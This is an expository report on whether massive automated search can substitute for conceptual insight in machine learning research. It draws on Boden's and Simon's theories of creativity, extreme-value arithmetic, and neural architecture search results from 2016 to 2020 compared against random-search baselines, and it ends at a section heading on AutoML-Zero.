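# Whether massive parallel search can substitute for conceptual insight in machine learning research

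## What search and insight mean in machine learning research

In machine learning, programs learn abilities from data instead of following rules written by hand. Researchers think of new ways to build and train these programs, then run experiments to see which ones work. Increasingly, computers also generate the designs to test. A program can draw designs at random, alter the best earlier ones, or ask a language model to write new ones, and it can do this thousands of times unattended. People disagree about whether trial and error on that scale can substitute for the conceptual steps that researchers make, partly because they use "search" and "insight" loosely.

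A *model* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Training* changes the parameters step by step so that the model predicts example data better. The *optimizer* is the rule for changing the parameters in response to prediction errors. The *architecture* is the number of layers in the model, what each layer computes, and how the layers connect. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters. *Validation loss* is the prediction error on text held out from training, since a model can memorize the text it trained on. It is often measured in bits per byte, and lower is better.

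### The parts of a search

Suppose a researcher wants a small language model to predict text well and must choose its learning rate and its depth, meaning the number of layers. The researcher lists five learning rates and four depths. The twenty possible pairs are the *search space*, the set of all candidates the search can produce. One part of a program, the *proposer*, picks a pair. Another part, the *evaluator*, trains a model with those settings for ten minutes and measures its validation loss. Selection then keeps the pair with the lowest loss. Trying all twenty pairs takes 200 minutes on one machine.

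Ten minutes of training is a *proxy task*, a short experiment that stands in for the week-long run the researcher cares about. The gain *transfers* if the winning pair also wins in the week-long run, which is not guaranteed.

The proposer is the part that people vary most. It can try all twenty pairs in order, or draw pairs independently at random, ignoring earlier scores. Random drawing is the *random-sampling baseline*, the control for judging more sophisticated proposers. The proposer can also change one setting of the best pair so far, which is a simple form of *evolutionary search*, or it can be a language model that uses the earlier scores to suggest what to try next. With this space, though, no proposer can return a sixth learning rate or a model with no layers. The researcher fixed the space, the objective and the evaluator before the first run, and together these make up the *formulation*.

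In this report, an insight is either a step that changes the formulation of the problem or an explanation that correctly predicts untested cases. This is easier to apply than the usual meaning, a flash of understanding, which is hard to observe in a person and harder in a program. In the example, the researcher might work out that the deeper models fail because signals grow from layer to layer, and add a rescaling operation that none of the twenty candidates had. Or the researcher might derive a rule for how the best learning rate shrinks with depth, and use it to correctly predict the best rate for a depth that nobody has trained.

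The definition doesn't specify who or what takes the step, so a program could qualify. It also covers trivial changes to the formulation, such as adding a sixth learning rate, that nobody would call insights.

### Exploring a space and changing it

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, ran into the same edge with a distinction that maps closely onto this one. Boden starts from the "conceptual space", a style of thinking with rules that generate everything belonging to it: a theory of molecules, say, or a school of painting. *Exploratory* creativity moves around inside the space and finds things nobody had noticed there. *Transformational* creativity alters or drops one of the rules, so that ideas become available which the old rules could not have generated. Boden's standard example is benzene. While chemists took organic molecules to be open strings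 of carbon atoms, a ring was not among the possibilities. August Kekulé closed the string, and the whole field of aromatic chemistry followed. (Boden also has a third kind, which combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.)

Calling work exploration does not disparage it in this scheme, since Boden thinks scientists, including Crick and Watson, explore for nearly all of their working time. Boden admits that the line between exploration and transformation is blurred. Any change of rule, however small, permits something that was not possible before, so somebody has to judge whether a change is a tweak or a transformation. Boden counts tweaks as exploration, and the sixth learning rate belongs there as well.

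Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that scientific discovery needed no separate theory. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) argued that scientists, like chess players and diagnosing physicians, use *heuristic search*, moving through a space of possibilities with rules of thumb to decide where to look next. Simon and colleagues built programs to illustrate this, including BACON, which looked for laws in tables of numbers.

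Such a program needs only two rules of thumb to find Kepler's third law from each planet's distance from the sun, D, and the time it takes to go round, P. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio; if one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. D and P rise together, so it tries D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so it tries their product, D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies D²/P by D/P and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as the law states. Simon reports elsewhere that four of fourteen college students also found the law when they were given the numbers without being told what they measured.

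Boden objects that programs like BACON were "spoon-fed with the relevant questions". Their makers had primed them to look for mathematical relations, starting with simple ones. On this view, the breakthrough of Galileo and Kepler's age was to ask whether events in nature follow mathematical patterns at all. In the terms used here, the programs' makers supplied the formulation.

Simon answered that scientists search spaces of problems, representations and instruments as well as hypotheses. A new formulation would then be the result of a search in one of those other spaces. But the evidence for this part of his argument is weaker. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995), Simon concedes that the most important discoveries often have to wait for somebody to find a good representation, such as differential equations, or an instrument, such as the thermometer. He also calls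 genuinely new discoveries by programs all too rare. The simulations established only that search finds the law once the program has been given the right columns of numbers.

Simon's account of insight is more useful for machine learning than the general thesis. He treats insight as recognition. Fleming saw bacteria dissolving at the edge of a mold, knew enough to be surprised, and then looked for the mechanism. Surprise depends on expectations, which depend on knowledge. An automatic search that stores only a final score for each candidate discards most of what could have surprised a researcher, such as a loss curve that stalls and then suddenly drops.

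Selection also discards ideas. In an interview on the site Gradient Flow, Kenneth Stanley, a researcher who evolves neural networks, described machine learning research as itself a search for better algorithms, with reviewers doing the selection. In his account, reviewers want a method to beat a benchmark or come with a proof, so the field loses ideas that do neither yet but might have led somewhere. Human research therefore works partly like search, with its own proposer and evaluator and some of the same defects.

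Boden thought a program could change its own space. The artist Karl Sims wrote an evolutionary graphics program that could nest one whole image-making program inside another. This nesting often produced pictures that bore no resemblance to their parents, but it also meant that nobody could steer the program. William Latham allowed only small changes, such as a new value for a number, and got images that he could not have imagined but that still looked like his work. Wild variation is easy to produce. According to Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the difficulty in art is stating one's values clearly enough for the program to do the selecting. Machine learning has an advantage here because validation loss is a value that a computer can calculate.

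In one hardware experiment, search found a solution outside the space its designers had in mind. A team at the University of Sussex used evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and tested the candidates as physical circuits. The winner was a crude radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Boden counts the circuit as a real novelty because nobody had put radio reception into the formulation, at least not knowingly. But its behaviour depended on where the monitor stood, the order in which the team had set some switches, and a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in, so it was unlikely to work in another room.

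### The space of all programs

A logical objection to all of this is that every architecture, optimizer and training recipe is a program, and every program is a finite string of symbols. The set of all such strings therefore already contains every method that anyone has invented or will invent. An apparent change of search space is then only a move from one region of this set to another, which is still search.

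Wiggins (2006) worked out a version of the argument in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, while trying to make Boden's ideas precise. Wiggins posits a universe of all possible concepts and three sets of rules: one decides which concepts belong to the current space, one determines how a creator moves from concept to concept, and one assigns value. These correspond well to search space, proposer and evaluator. If the current space were the whole universe, exploration could in principle reach everything and transformation would be unnecessary. If the space is smaller, changing its rules means choosing a new rule set from the collection of possible rule sets, which is also exploration, but one level up.

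Wiggins also shows that Boden's ranking of transformation above exploration does not follow from the definitions. A transformation might add only one dull concept to the space, while an exploration might find a concept that was already there but extraordinarily hard to find. Wiggins also identifies a case that Boden's account did not allow for, in which a concept belongs to the space but no sequence of the creator's moves leads to it. Changing the search method can then matter as much as changing the space.

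Boden replied that exploration leaves the initial rules of the space unchanged, while transformation alters some of them. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, which is that the difference, though real, is not deep.

A better reply uses probability instead of membership to define a conceptual space. In *Transformation Is All You Need*, Luke and Cronin drop the rule that divides valid concepts from invalid ones. They describe a space by a probability distribution over possible next finds, given everything found so far. On this account, Kekulé's predecessors had no rule against rings, but a ring was so unusual that they were unlikely to think of it. A transformation is a change in the distribution that makes such unlikely candidates likely enough to find.

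There are about 10³⁰¹ different strings of 125 bytes, the length of a very short program, so knowing that a good program exists among them doesn't help find it. The length of the search depends on p, the probability that a single draw from the proposer is good, because the first success takes 1/p draws on average. If p is one in a billion and each test takes ten minutes, the average wait on one machine is about 19,000 years. If somebody restricts the space or changes the proposer so that p rises to one in a thousand, the wait falls to about a week, even though the same winning program might be within reach of both searches.

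Searching over formulations, rather than within one, still takes a lot of compute, because scoring each formulation requires running a search inside it. Running a thousand ten-minute tests for each of a thousand formulations would take 19 years on one machine. Luke and Cronin argue more generally that search at the higher level is likely to be much slower and probably needs a different objective, since the quality of a way of searching differs from the quality of any one thing it finds.

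The *Précis of The creative mind* (1994), a summary of Boden's main book, separates "improbabilist" creativity, which makes unlikely combinations, from the deeper "impossibilist" kind, which produces what could not have come up before. If insight is defined by probability alone, as in this reply, impossibilist creativity becomes an extreme case of the improbabilist kind, and insight becomes a matter of degree. That seems acceptable, because the dispute over words then becomes a question of how much a given step raised the chance of a good candidate and how many trials would have done the same.

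### Three claims

People who argue about search and insight tend to make one of three claims, and they often use evidence for one to support another.

- **Replacement.** With enough trials, search inside some general formulation reaches whatever researchers would have reached by conceptual steps.
- **Refinement.** Search only improves candidates inside a formulation, and the formulations come from people, or from models trained on what people wrote.
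- **Exchange.** Ideas and trials trade against each other at some rate, which differs from problem to problem and which experiments can estimate.

Luke and Cronin, who otherwise advocate transformation, make a point in favour of replacement. They allow that human creativity may be mostly a way to get around small working memory and habitual bias. Computers have these limits to a much lesser degree, so they might have little use for such creativity.

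In *The Immortal Science of ML*, the philosopher Mel Andrews (2025) rejects the idea that machine learning lets scientists learn from data without theory. Concepts enter when people formulate the problem, collect and curate the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Andrews argues that projects which suppress these assumptions mistake statistical artifacts for discoveries. The argument applies in part to automated research. It gives good reason to think that every search depends on some formulation of the problem, but it does not show that a person must supply a new one each time. Someone who holds that search can replace insight needs only one formulation that is general enough.

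The exchange claim is the easiest of the three to test, and it partly covers the other two. Search replaces insight in practice if a few thousand extra trials can achieve as much as a good idea, but it only refines existing ideas if no feasible number of trials can.

### What more trials buy

A simple model gives a first estimate of the rate. It assumes that the quality of the proposer's candidates follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The search draws n candidates and keeps the best, and the model estimates how far that candidate's quality exceeds the average.

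*Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives an upper limit of σ√(2 ln n) on the expected maximum of n normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ, where ln is the natural logarithm. For any positive number s, the exponential of s times the largest value is at most the sum of the exponentials of s times each value. Each of those exponentials averages exp(s²σ²/2), so their sum averages n·exp(s²σ²/2). Because the exponential function curves upward, the exponential of s times the *expected* maximum is also at most n·exp(s²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by s shows that the expected maximum is at most (ln n)/s + sσ²/2. This expression is smallest when s = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n).

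The limit is loose when n is small. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an exact value of 2.51 standard deviations for 100 draws, while the limit is 3.03. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which works up to a hundred million draws.

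| Trials | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Limit √(2 ln n) | Gain from the last hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 4.29 | 1.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 5.26 | 1.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 5.69 | 6.07 | 0.83 |

The first hundred trials improve the best result more than the next 9,900 do. If candidates average a validation loss of 1.00 bits per byte with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 100 should score about 0.975. An idea that improves every candidate by 0.01, or one standard deviation, would lower that to about 0.965. Reaching 0.965 without the idea would take about 2,600 trials, or 26 times as many. A laboratory already running 10,000 trials would need about a hundred times as many to match the same idea. The number of trials needed to match an idea of a given size grows with the amount of search already being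 done.

This assumes that the idea helps the top candidates as much as the ordinary ones, but many ideas do not. For example, a fix for unstable training can improve the bad candidates without improving the best one.

An idea that widens the spread has an even larger effect, because every figure in the second column scales with σ. If the standard deviation doubles, the expected best of 100 trials is 5.02 old standard deviations above the mean, which would otherwise take about two million trials. Even if doubling the spread also lowers the mean by one old standard deviation, the expected best result is higher once there are at least four trials.

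Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, applied this model to people. They observe that most organizations would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 decent ones. They say the quality of the chosen idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, the variance in their quality, and the ability to tell which is best. In their experiment, groups whose members first worked alone produced about three times as many ideas per unit of time as groups that worked together throughout, and their ideas were better on average. Ideas that built on earlier ideas were worse than the rest. Both kinds of group were poor at recognizing their best ideas. An automatic evaluator is usually better at this, although its scores are noisy, so selection favours candidates that scored well by luck.

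The arithmetic assumes that the distribution stays fixed. Nobel's limit holds even if the draws depend on each other, but an evolutionary search or a language model that uses past scores changes the distribution as it goes, ideally raising the mean. The table describes the baseline of random sampling. Any improvement over that baseline with the same number of trials comes from learning between draws.

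The other assumption is the bell curve, and changing it can reverse the conclusions. Rare large wins strongly favour search. If the chance of exceeding a quality x falls off only as 1/x², each hundredfold increase in trials makes the expected best about ten times as large. An exponential tail is a middle case, where each hundredfold increase adds the same 4.6 standard deviations. A hard ceiling limits the gains from search. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 100 trials averages 0.990 and the best of 10,000 averages 0.9999, so the extra 9,900 trials improve the result by less than one percent.

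Scores in machine learning often have a ceiling. Text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, and a space of twenty settings has a best member that a search will soon find. Plotting a search's best score so far against the logarithm of the number of trials can suggest how its scores are distributed. The curve bends upward if the distribution has a heavy tail, is straight if the tail is exponential, bends gently downward if the distribution is normal, and flattens if there is a ceiling.

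## Neural architecture search and its random-search controls, 2016 to 2020

In March 2018 Jeff Dean, one of the leaders of Google's AI research, suggested in a conference keynote that Google might one day replace machine learning expertise with 100 times as much computation. His only example was *neural architecture search*, in which a program proposes network designs, trains them and keeps the best.

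Rachel Thomas, who taught deep learning to beginners, objected that choosing an architecture is rarely the hard part of a project. She had counted more than thirty steps in building a machine learning product. She saw no evidence that each new problem needs its own architecture, and thought most people could reuse a published one. She preferred tools that help a person decide, such as a program that charts how training responds to different learning rates so that the user can quickly pick a good one.

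Even if Thomas was right, search might still have replaced expertise in the one step it automated. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers built several generations of architecture search methods and then, rather late, compared them with random sampling. The methods are no longer current, but the comparisons are still among the best-controlled evidence on search in machine learning.

### A network that proposes networks

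The modern wave began when Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the controller, to generate descriptions of other networks. They tested this mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The candidates were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect patterns.

The controller generates a description of a network one choice at a time. For each layer, it picks a filter height and a filter width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, which makes 64 possible versions of a layer. It also picks which earlier layers feed into the new one. For each choice, it assigns a probability to every option, draws one, and uses it as input for the next choice.

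A machine then builds the network, trains it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and measures its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. The reward, R, is the cube of that accuracy. Cubing enlarges the differences between high accuracies, so an improvement from 90% to 95% raises the reward from 0.729 to 0.857.

The controller learns by a rule called REINFORCE. For each network it adjusts its own parameters in proportion to

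(R − b) × the gradient of log P(choices),

where P is the probability it gave to the choices it made and b is a running average of earlier results. If a network beats the average, all the choices in it become more likely next time, and if it falls short they become less likely. The rule gives credit to every choice in a good network, including the harmful ones. Only over thousands of networks do the useful choices separate from those that happened to be in good company.

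Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. A later Google paper reports that this took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, but the 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* gives two weeks, or 11,200 GPU-days.

The best network found by the search had 39 layers and an error rate of 4.47%. The researchers then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. They had also fixed the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and tuned the training settings after the search. The best hand-designed network in their comparison, a version of DenseNet, had an error rate of 3.46%. So the search, with some expert help, roughly matched expert design on a benchmark that experts had worked on for years.

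They also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies to each word in turn while carrying a memory forward. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous best model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error per word, and lower is better. The controller tried 15,000 of the about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells in the search space.

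### Repeated cells in a fixed frame

Searching directly on ImageNet, with its 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, would have taken far too much computation. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) made the search smaller. They had noticed that successful hand-designed networks repeat the same small motif many times, so they fixed the overall layout by hand and let the search design only two small modules, or *cells*: a normal cell, which keeps the image size, and a reduction cell, which halves its height and width. The final network, NASNet, stacks copies of these cells, each with its own weights.

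A cell consists of five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs from the results computed so far, an operation to apply to each, and a way of combining them. The thirteen operations, mostly convolutions and pooling of various sizes, came from the literature on convolutional networks. This still leaves about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to fill in one cell, counting duplicates, but all of them use parts and a frame that people already knew to work. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) points out that prior knowledge of this kind makes a search space smaller and the search simpler.

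The search trained each candidate as a small network for only 20 epochs. It evaluated 20,000 candidates in four days on about 500 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days, and the researchers then fully trained the top 250. The best cells transferred well to ImageNet, where a large network built from them and trained from scratch reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network. SENet, a hand-designed network that had not yet been published, had the same accuracy but needed almost twice as much computation per image.

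Zoph and colleagues also tried random search in the same space. After the short training, the best model from the trained controller beat the best one from random search by more than a percentage point. But they said the gap was smaller than in the 2016 work, and took this as a sign that the space was well constructed. They called the new search space, not the search method, their main contribution.

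In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) replaced the controller with evolution to find AmoebaNet. Their program started with a population of 100 random architectures from the NASNet space. In each cycle, it drew 25 members of the population at random, copied the most accurate, and changed one connection or operation in the copy. It then trained the copy for 25 epochs, added it to the population, and removed the oldest member, regardless of its accuracy.

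Removing the oldest architecture rather than the worst protects the search from lucky scores. Training is noisy, so a mediocre architecture sometimes scores well once. If the search removed the worst instead, that architecture could stay in the population for the whole experiment and have many descendants. When the search removes the oldest, an architecture survives only if its unmodified or slightly modified copies also score well when trained from scratch.

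This search also covered 20,000 models, using 450 GPUs for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. At NASNet's size, the resulting network had practically the same accuracy on ImageNet as NASNet, 82.8%. When the team enlarged the network to 469 million parameters, it reached 83.9%, a record at the time.

Real and colleagues ran evolution, the trained controller and random search five times each, with the same code and the same number of trials. Evolution improved fastest at first, the controller caught up, and both beat random search. The evolved networks still outperformed the random ones after full-size training. This is the best evidence from the period that using earlier results to choose later trials helps, though each run took thousands of GPU-days.

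The team also looked for patterns in what evolution kept. The evolved cells had more connections into the output than random cells, by three standard deviations. The researchers varied this number deliberately and confirmed that accuracy rises with it. This is a small insight by the definition used here, because the pattern correctly predicted new cases. However, the researchers identified the pattern rather than the search, and hand-designed networks had already shown the same effect.

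### Cutting the cost by sharing weights

Almost all of this computation went into training networks that the search then discarded along with their weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that keeps the weights. ENAS builds one large graph that contains every candidate as a subgraph. Each operation at each position has a single set of weights, shared by all candidates that use that operation there.

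ENAS alternates between two phases. It first trains the shared weights for one pass through the data, using candidates sampled by the controller. Then it freezes the weights and trains the controller, scoring each candidate on a small batch of validation images. Scoring a candidate this way takes a moment instead of hours. At the end, ENAS trains the most promising candidate from scratch. The search for image cells took 11.5 hours on one GPU.

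Shared weights are a compromise between all the candidates that use them. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge and that sharing prevents any one architecture from reaching its best performance. A candidate can therefore look better or worse in the shared graph than it would if trained alone.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, went further and dropped the controller. Normally each connection in a cell carries exactly one operation, so the search has to try the alternatives separately. DARTS puts all eight available operations on every connection at once and averages their outputs. Operation o gets the weight

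exp(α_o) / (the sum of exp(α) over all eight operations),

where each α is an adjustable number. If one operation has α = 2 and the other seven have α = 0, it supplies 51% of the mixture. Because the α values vary smoothly, the program can calculate how a small change in each would affect the validation loss, and adjust all of them together.

The search alternates between fitting the network's weights to the training data and fitting the α values to the validation data. Fitting both to the same data instead produced a cell with an error of 4.16%, worse than random search. When the search ends, the program keeps the strongest operations and deletes the rest. Each run took a day on a single GPU, and the team kept the best cell from four runs.

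The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the main methods. All but the first used cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training image. GPU-days are only roughly comparable because the chips differed.

| Method | Candidates trained separately | GPU-days of search | Test error | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | 12,800 | 11,200 to 22,400 | 3.65% | 37.4 |
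| NASNet-A | 20,000 | about 2,000 | 2.65% | 3.3 |
| AmoebaNet-B | about 20,000 | 3,150 | 2.55% | 2.8 |
| ENAS | none | about 0.5 | 2.89% | 4.6 |
| DARTS | none | 4 | 2.76% | 3.3 |
| Best of 24 random cells from the DARTS space | 24 | 4 | 3.29% | 3.2 |

In two years, the compute required fell by a factor of several thousand, and the error fell from 3.65% to under 3%, partly because of cutout. The compute savings came from researchers changing how the search worked and had little to do with trying more candidates. Alternatively, the last row of the table suggests that good cells were not very hard to find.

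### The comparison with random sampling

Early random baselines were weak. Pham and colleagues tested one random pair of cells, which had an error of 6.77%, compared with 3.54% for ENAS without cutout, and concluded that the controller mattered. But one sample gives little idea of how well the best of a few hundred would perform. Liu and colleagues sampled 24 image cells and 8 recurrent cells. They acknowledged that random search was competitive and that this reflected the importance of the search space.

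Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search the same compute budget as DARTS, two GPU-days. They treated architecture search as a special case of hyperparameter optimization, where random search with early stopping was already a standard method. Their program trains each random architecture for one epoch, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats this up to 300 epochs. Stopping poor candidates early let it evaluate more than 300 recurrent cells within the budget.

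On Penn Treebank, the best randomly sampled cell reached a perplexity of 56.4. DARTS had reported 55.7 for its own method and 59.4 for a random baseline of eight cells. Most of its apparent advantage therefore came from testing so few random cells. ENAS had a published perplexity of 56.3, which Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce. On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS.

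The next experiment combined random sampling with weight sharing. The program trained the shared weights on random architectures, used them to score 2,000 more, and retrained the best. This reached a perplexity of 55.5, better than any earlier architecture search in the comparison, but repeating the experiment with different random seeds gave 56.5. Changing the seeds, which fix the random numbers used in a run, such as the starting weights, affected the result more than the choice between DARTS and plain random search. A hand-designed recurrent network with a modified output layer did better than all of these, at 54.4.

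Li and Talwalkar also checked twelve architecture search papers from leading conferences since 2018. None supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

In the same month, Christian Sciuto, Kaicheng Yu and colleagues isolated the search step in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They ran DARTS, ENAS and a third method, NAO, with several seeds and found that, on average, the resulting architectures did about as well as ones drawn at random from the same spaces. They also trained every architecture in a small space separately and found that the ranking by shared weights did not reflect the true ranking, which suggests that the methods were using an unreliable measure to choose architectures.

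Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) ran the broadest control, covering eight methods and five image datasets, in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*. For each combination of method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same space, and trained both groups with the method's own code. They calculated how much better the average searched architecture did than the average random one. This test is easier for a method to pass than a comparison with random search, which would keep the best of its random draws.

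Across the forty combinations of method and dataset, the mean improvement over random architectures was only 0.14%. The searched architectures did worse than the random ones in thirteen combinations, and only one method, PDARTS, a successor to DARTS, beat them on all five datasets. The methods did well more consistently on CIFAR-10, where their designers had tuned them, than on the other datasets.

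Yang and colleagues tested only searches that took less than four GPU-days, so their result does not contradict the large AmoebaNet experiment, in which evolution beat random search. But it is evidence against the idea that a search using so little compute could deliver the same benefit.

### Where the accuracy came from

To see why random architectures did so well, Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random cells from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. The cells' accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS cell, at 97.24%, is about as good as the best of three or four random draws, allowing for differences in training code.

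Applying the bell-curve model from the previous section to these numbers, Dean's factor of 100, from 100 random trials to 10,000, would raise the expected best accuracy from 97.61% to 97.92%, a gain of 0.31 points. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the model predicts 97.67% for the best of 214 cells, slightly more than the real best, and the scores extend further below the average than above it, as they would near a ceiling.

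Some of the spread was also due to chance. Retraining 32 cells with a different seed changed their accuracy by 0.13 points on average and reversed the order of about a quarter of all pairs. Changing the number of cells in the stack changed the ranking about as much. DARTS searches with 8 cells but builds the final network with 20, so gains found during the search may not carry over to the final network.

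Training methods affected accuracy far more than architecture search did. Eight random architectures were trained with a plain recipe and then with combinations of known tricks, including cutout, longer training, more filters and automatically chosen image distortions. Accuracy differed by over three percentage points between the plainest and fullest recipes, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record.

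Cutout alone lowered NASNet-A's error from 3.41% to 2.65%, which is more than the difference in error between NASNet and ENAS. With cutout, NASNet-A had an error of 2.40% at about 27 million parameters, while a hand-designed network of similar size had 2.56%.

Even the choice of operations made little difference. Yang and colleagues replaced the efficient convolutions in the DARTS space with deliberately inefficient ones and trained 56 random cells from the modified space. The distribution of accuracies shifted by only 0.18 points. The most likely reason nearly everything in the space worked is therefore the hand-designed frame that wires the cells into a deep stack. In this report's terms, most of the gain came from the formulation, which was set before the search began.

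A narrow search space guarantees that a search will return a good network, but it also prevents the search from returning anything very different. Yang and colleagues asked for more expressive spaces that contain bad networks as well as good ones, so that finding a good network would be evidence that the search method works.

Searches for better training techniques followed a similar course. Image classifiers usually train on rotated, recoloured or otherwise distorted copies of each picture so that they learn to ignore such changes. *AutoAugment* (2018), by Ekin Cubuk and colleagues, used a trained controller to search for the best distortions. Each policy consisted of five pairs of operations, and each operation had its own probability and strength, which allowed about 10³² policies. The controller tried about 15,000 of them on a proxy task with a small network and a reduced dataset. The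 resulting policies set records on several benchmarks, including an error of 1.5% on CIFAR-10.

A year later Cubuk and three colleagues, two of whom had also worked on AutoAugment, published *RandAugment* (2019). It picks distortions uniformly at random from a list of fourteen, and the user sets only how many to apply to each image and how strongly. A grid of about a hundred combinations covers these two settings. On ImageNet, with the standard ResNet-50 network, AutoAugment and RandAugment both reached 77.6% accuracy, up from 76.3% with ordinary augmentation. With a larger network, RandAugment reached 85.0% and AutoAugment 84.4%.

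RandAugment matched AutoAugment's learned policy with only two settings. The paper explains that the best distortion strength grows with the size of the network and the dataset, so a search on a small proxy task chooses distortions that are too weak for the real one. Two settings can be tuned without a proxy. AutoAugment had usefully established that stronger, more varied distortions help, but people found the simpler method by reconsidering the problem.

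The controls changed how careful researchers report results. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) provided a checklist for experiments. Other researchers published tables of architectures with their measured accuracies, which let anyone compare search methods in minutes on an ordinary processor, and *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) collected such benchmarks. This care in reporting has continued in work with language models. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting network and a conventional search then refines it. The final result excludes the starting network, because otherwise a search that found nothing better would still appear to have succeeded.

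### Where search earned its cost

Search produced useful results in these years, especially when the objective was easy to measure but hard for a person to reason about, such as speed on a particular device. A network's speed on a phone depends on memory, the chip and how the software groups operations, so counting arithmetic steps predicts it poorly. In *MnasNet* (2018), Mingxing Tan and colleagues ran candidate networks on a real phone and rewarded both accuracy and speed. Their network was 1.8 times as fast as MobileNetV2, a leading hand-designed network for phones, and 0.5 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. An expert could have tuned a network for one phone by hand, but would have had to start again for another phone.

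EfficientNet combined search with a human-designed scaling rule. Tan and Le (2019) used the same type of search to find a small base network, then enlarged it by increasing depth, width and image resolution together in fixed proportions, which they set with a small grid search. The largest version reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a scaled-up AmoebaNet with more than eight times as many parameters. EfficientNet became one of the most widely used image classifiers of its time. It is hard to say how much credit the search deserves, because the scaling rule also improved hand-designed networks such as ResNet.

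Swish, an activation function found by automated search, is a smaller case. An activation function is the simple curve that a network applies to each intermediate value, and for years the default was ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le built candidates from basic mathematical functions and tested them on a small image network. The best was Swish, x · sigmoid(βx), a smooth curve that dips slightly below zero before it rises. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points in a mobile version of NASNet and 0.6 points in a large hand-designed network. A gated variant later became standard in many large language models.

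The search space consisted of elementary functions, and nobody had built the answer into it. But Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had already proposed the same function with β = 1 in 2016, as had Stefan Elfwing and colleagues in early 2017. So the search found what researchers had found by reasoning at about the same time, and its large-scale tests persuaded more people to use the function. The same group at Google also searched for optimizers.

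### The transformer came from outside

In June 2017, a month before the NASNet paper, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues on another team at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, an architecture they had designed by hand. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size. The transformer uses an operation called attention to let every position in a text draw directly on every other position, so it can process all the words of a training text at once. Nearly all large language models since then are based on it.

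Zoph and Le's search for language models could not have found the transformer, however many trials it ran, because all 6 × 10¹⁶ designs in its search space were recurrent networks that differed only in the arithmetic inside the cell. Attention was already in use as an addition to recurrent networks, and a broader space might have included networks built from attention alone. But someone would have had to think of making the space that broad, and each candidate in it would have been much less likely to work.

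David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le later applied evolutionary search to the transformer in *The Evolved Transformer* (2019). They ran the search on English-to-German translation, in a space that could express the transformer, and included the transformer in the initial population. The resulting architecture matched the quality of the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. Its lead was greatest at the smallest size they tested, about seven million parameters, where it gained 0.7 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation. When they started the same search from random architectures, it produced much worse models.

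## Search from elementary operations, from AutoML-Zero (2020) to DiscoRL (2025)

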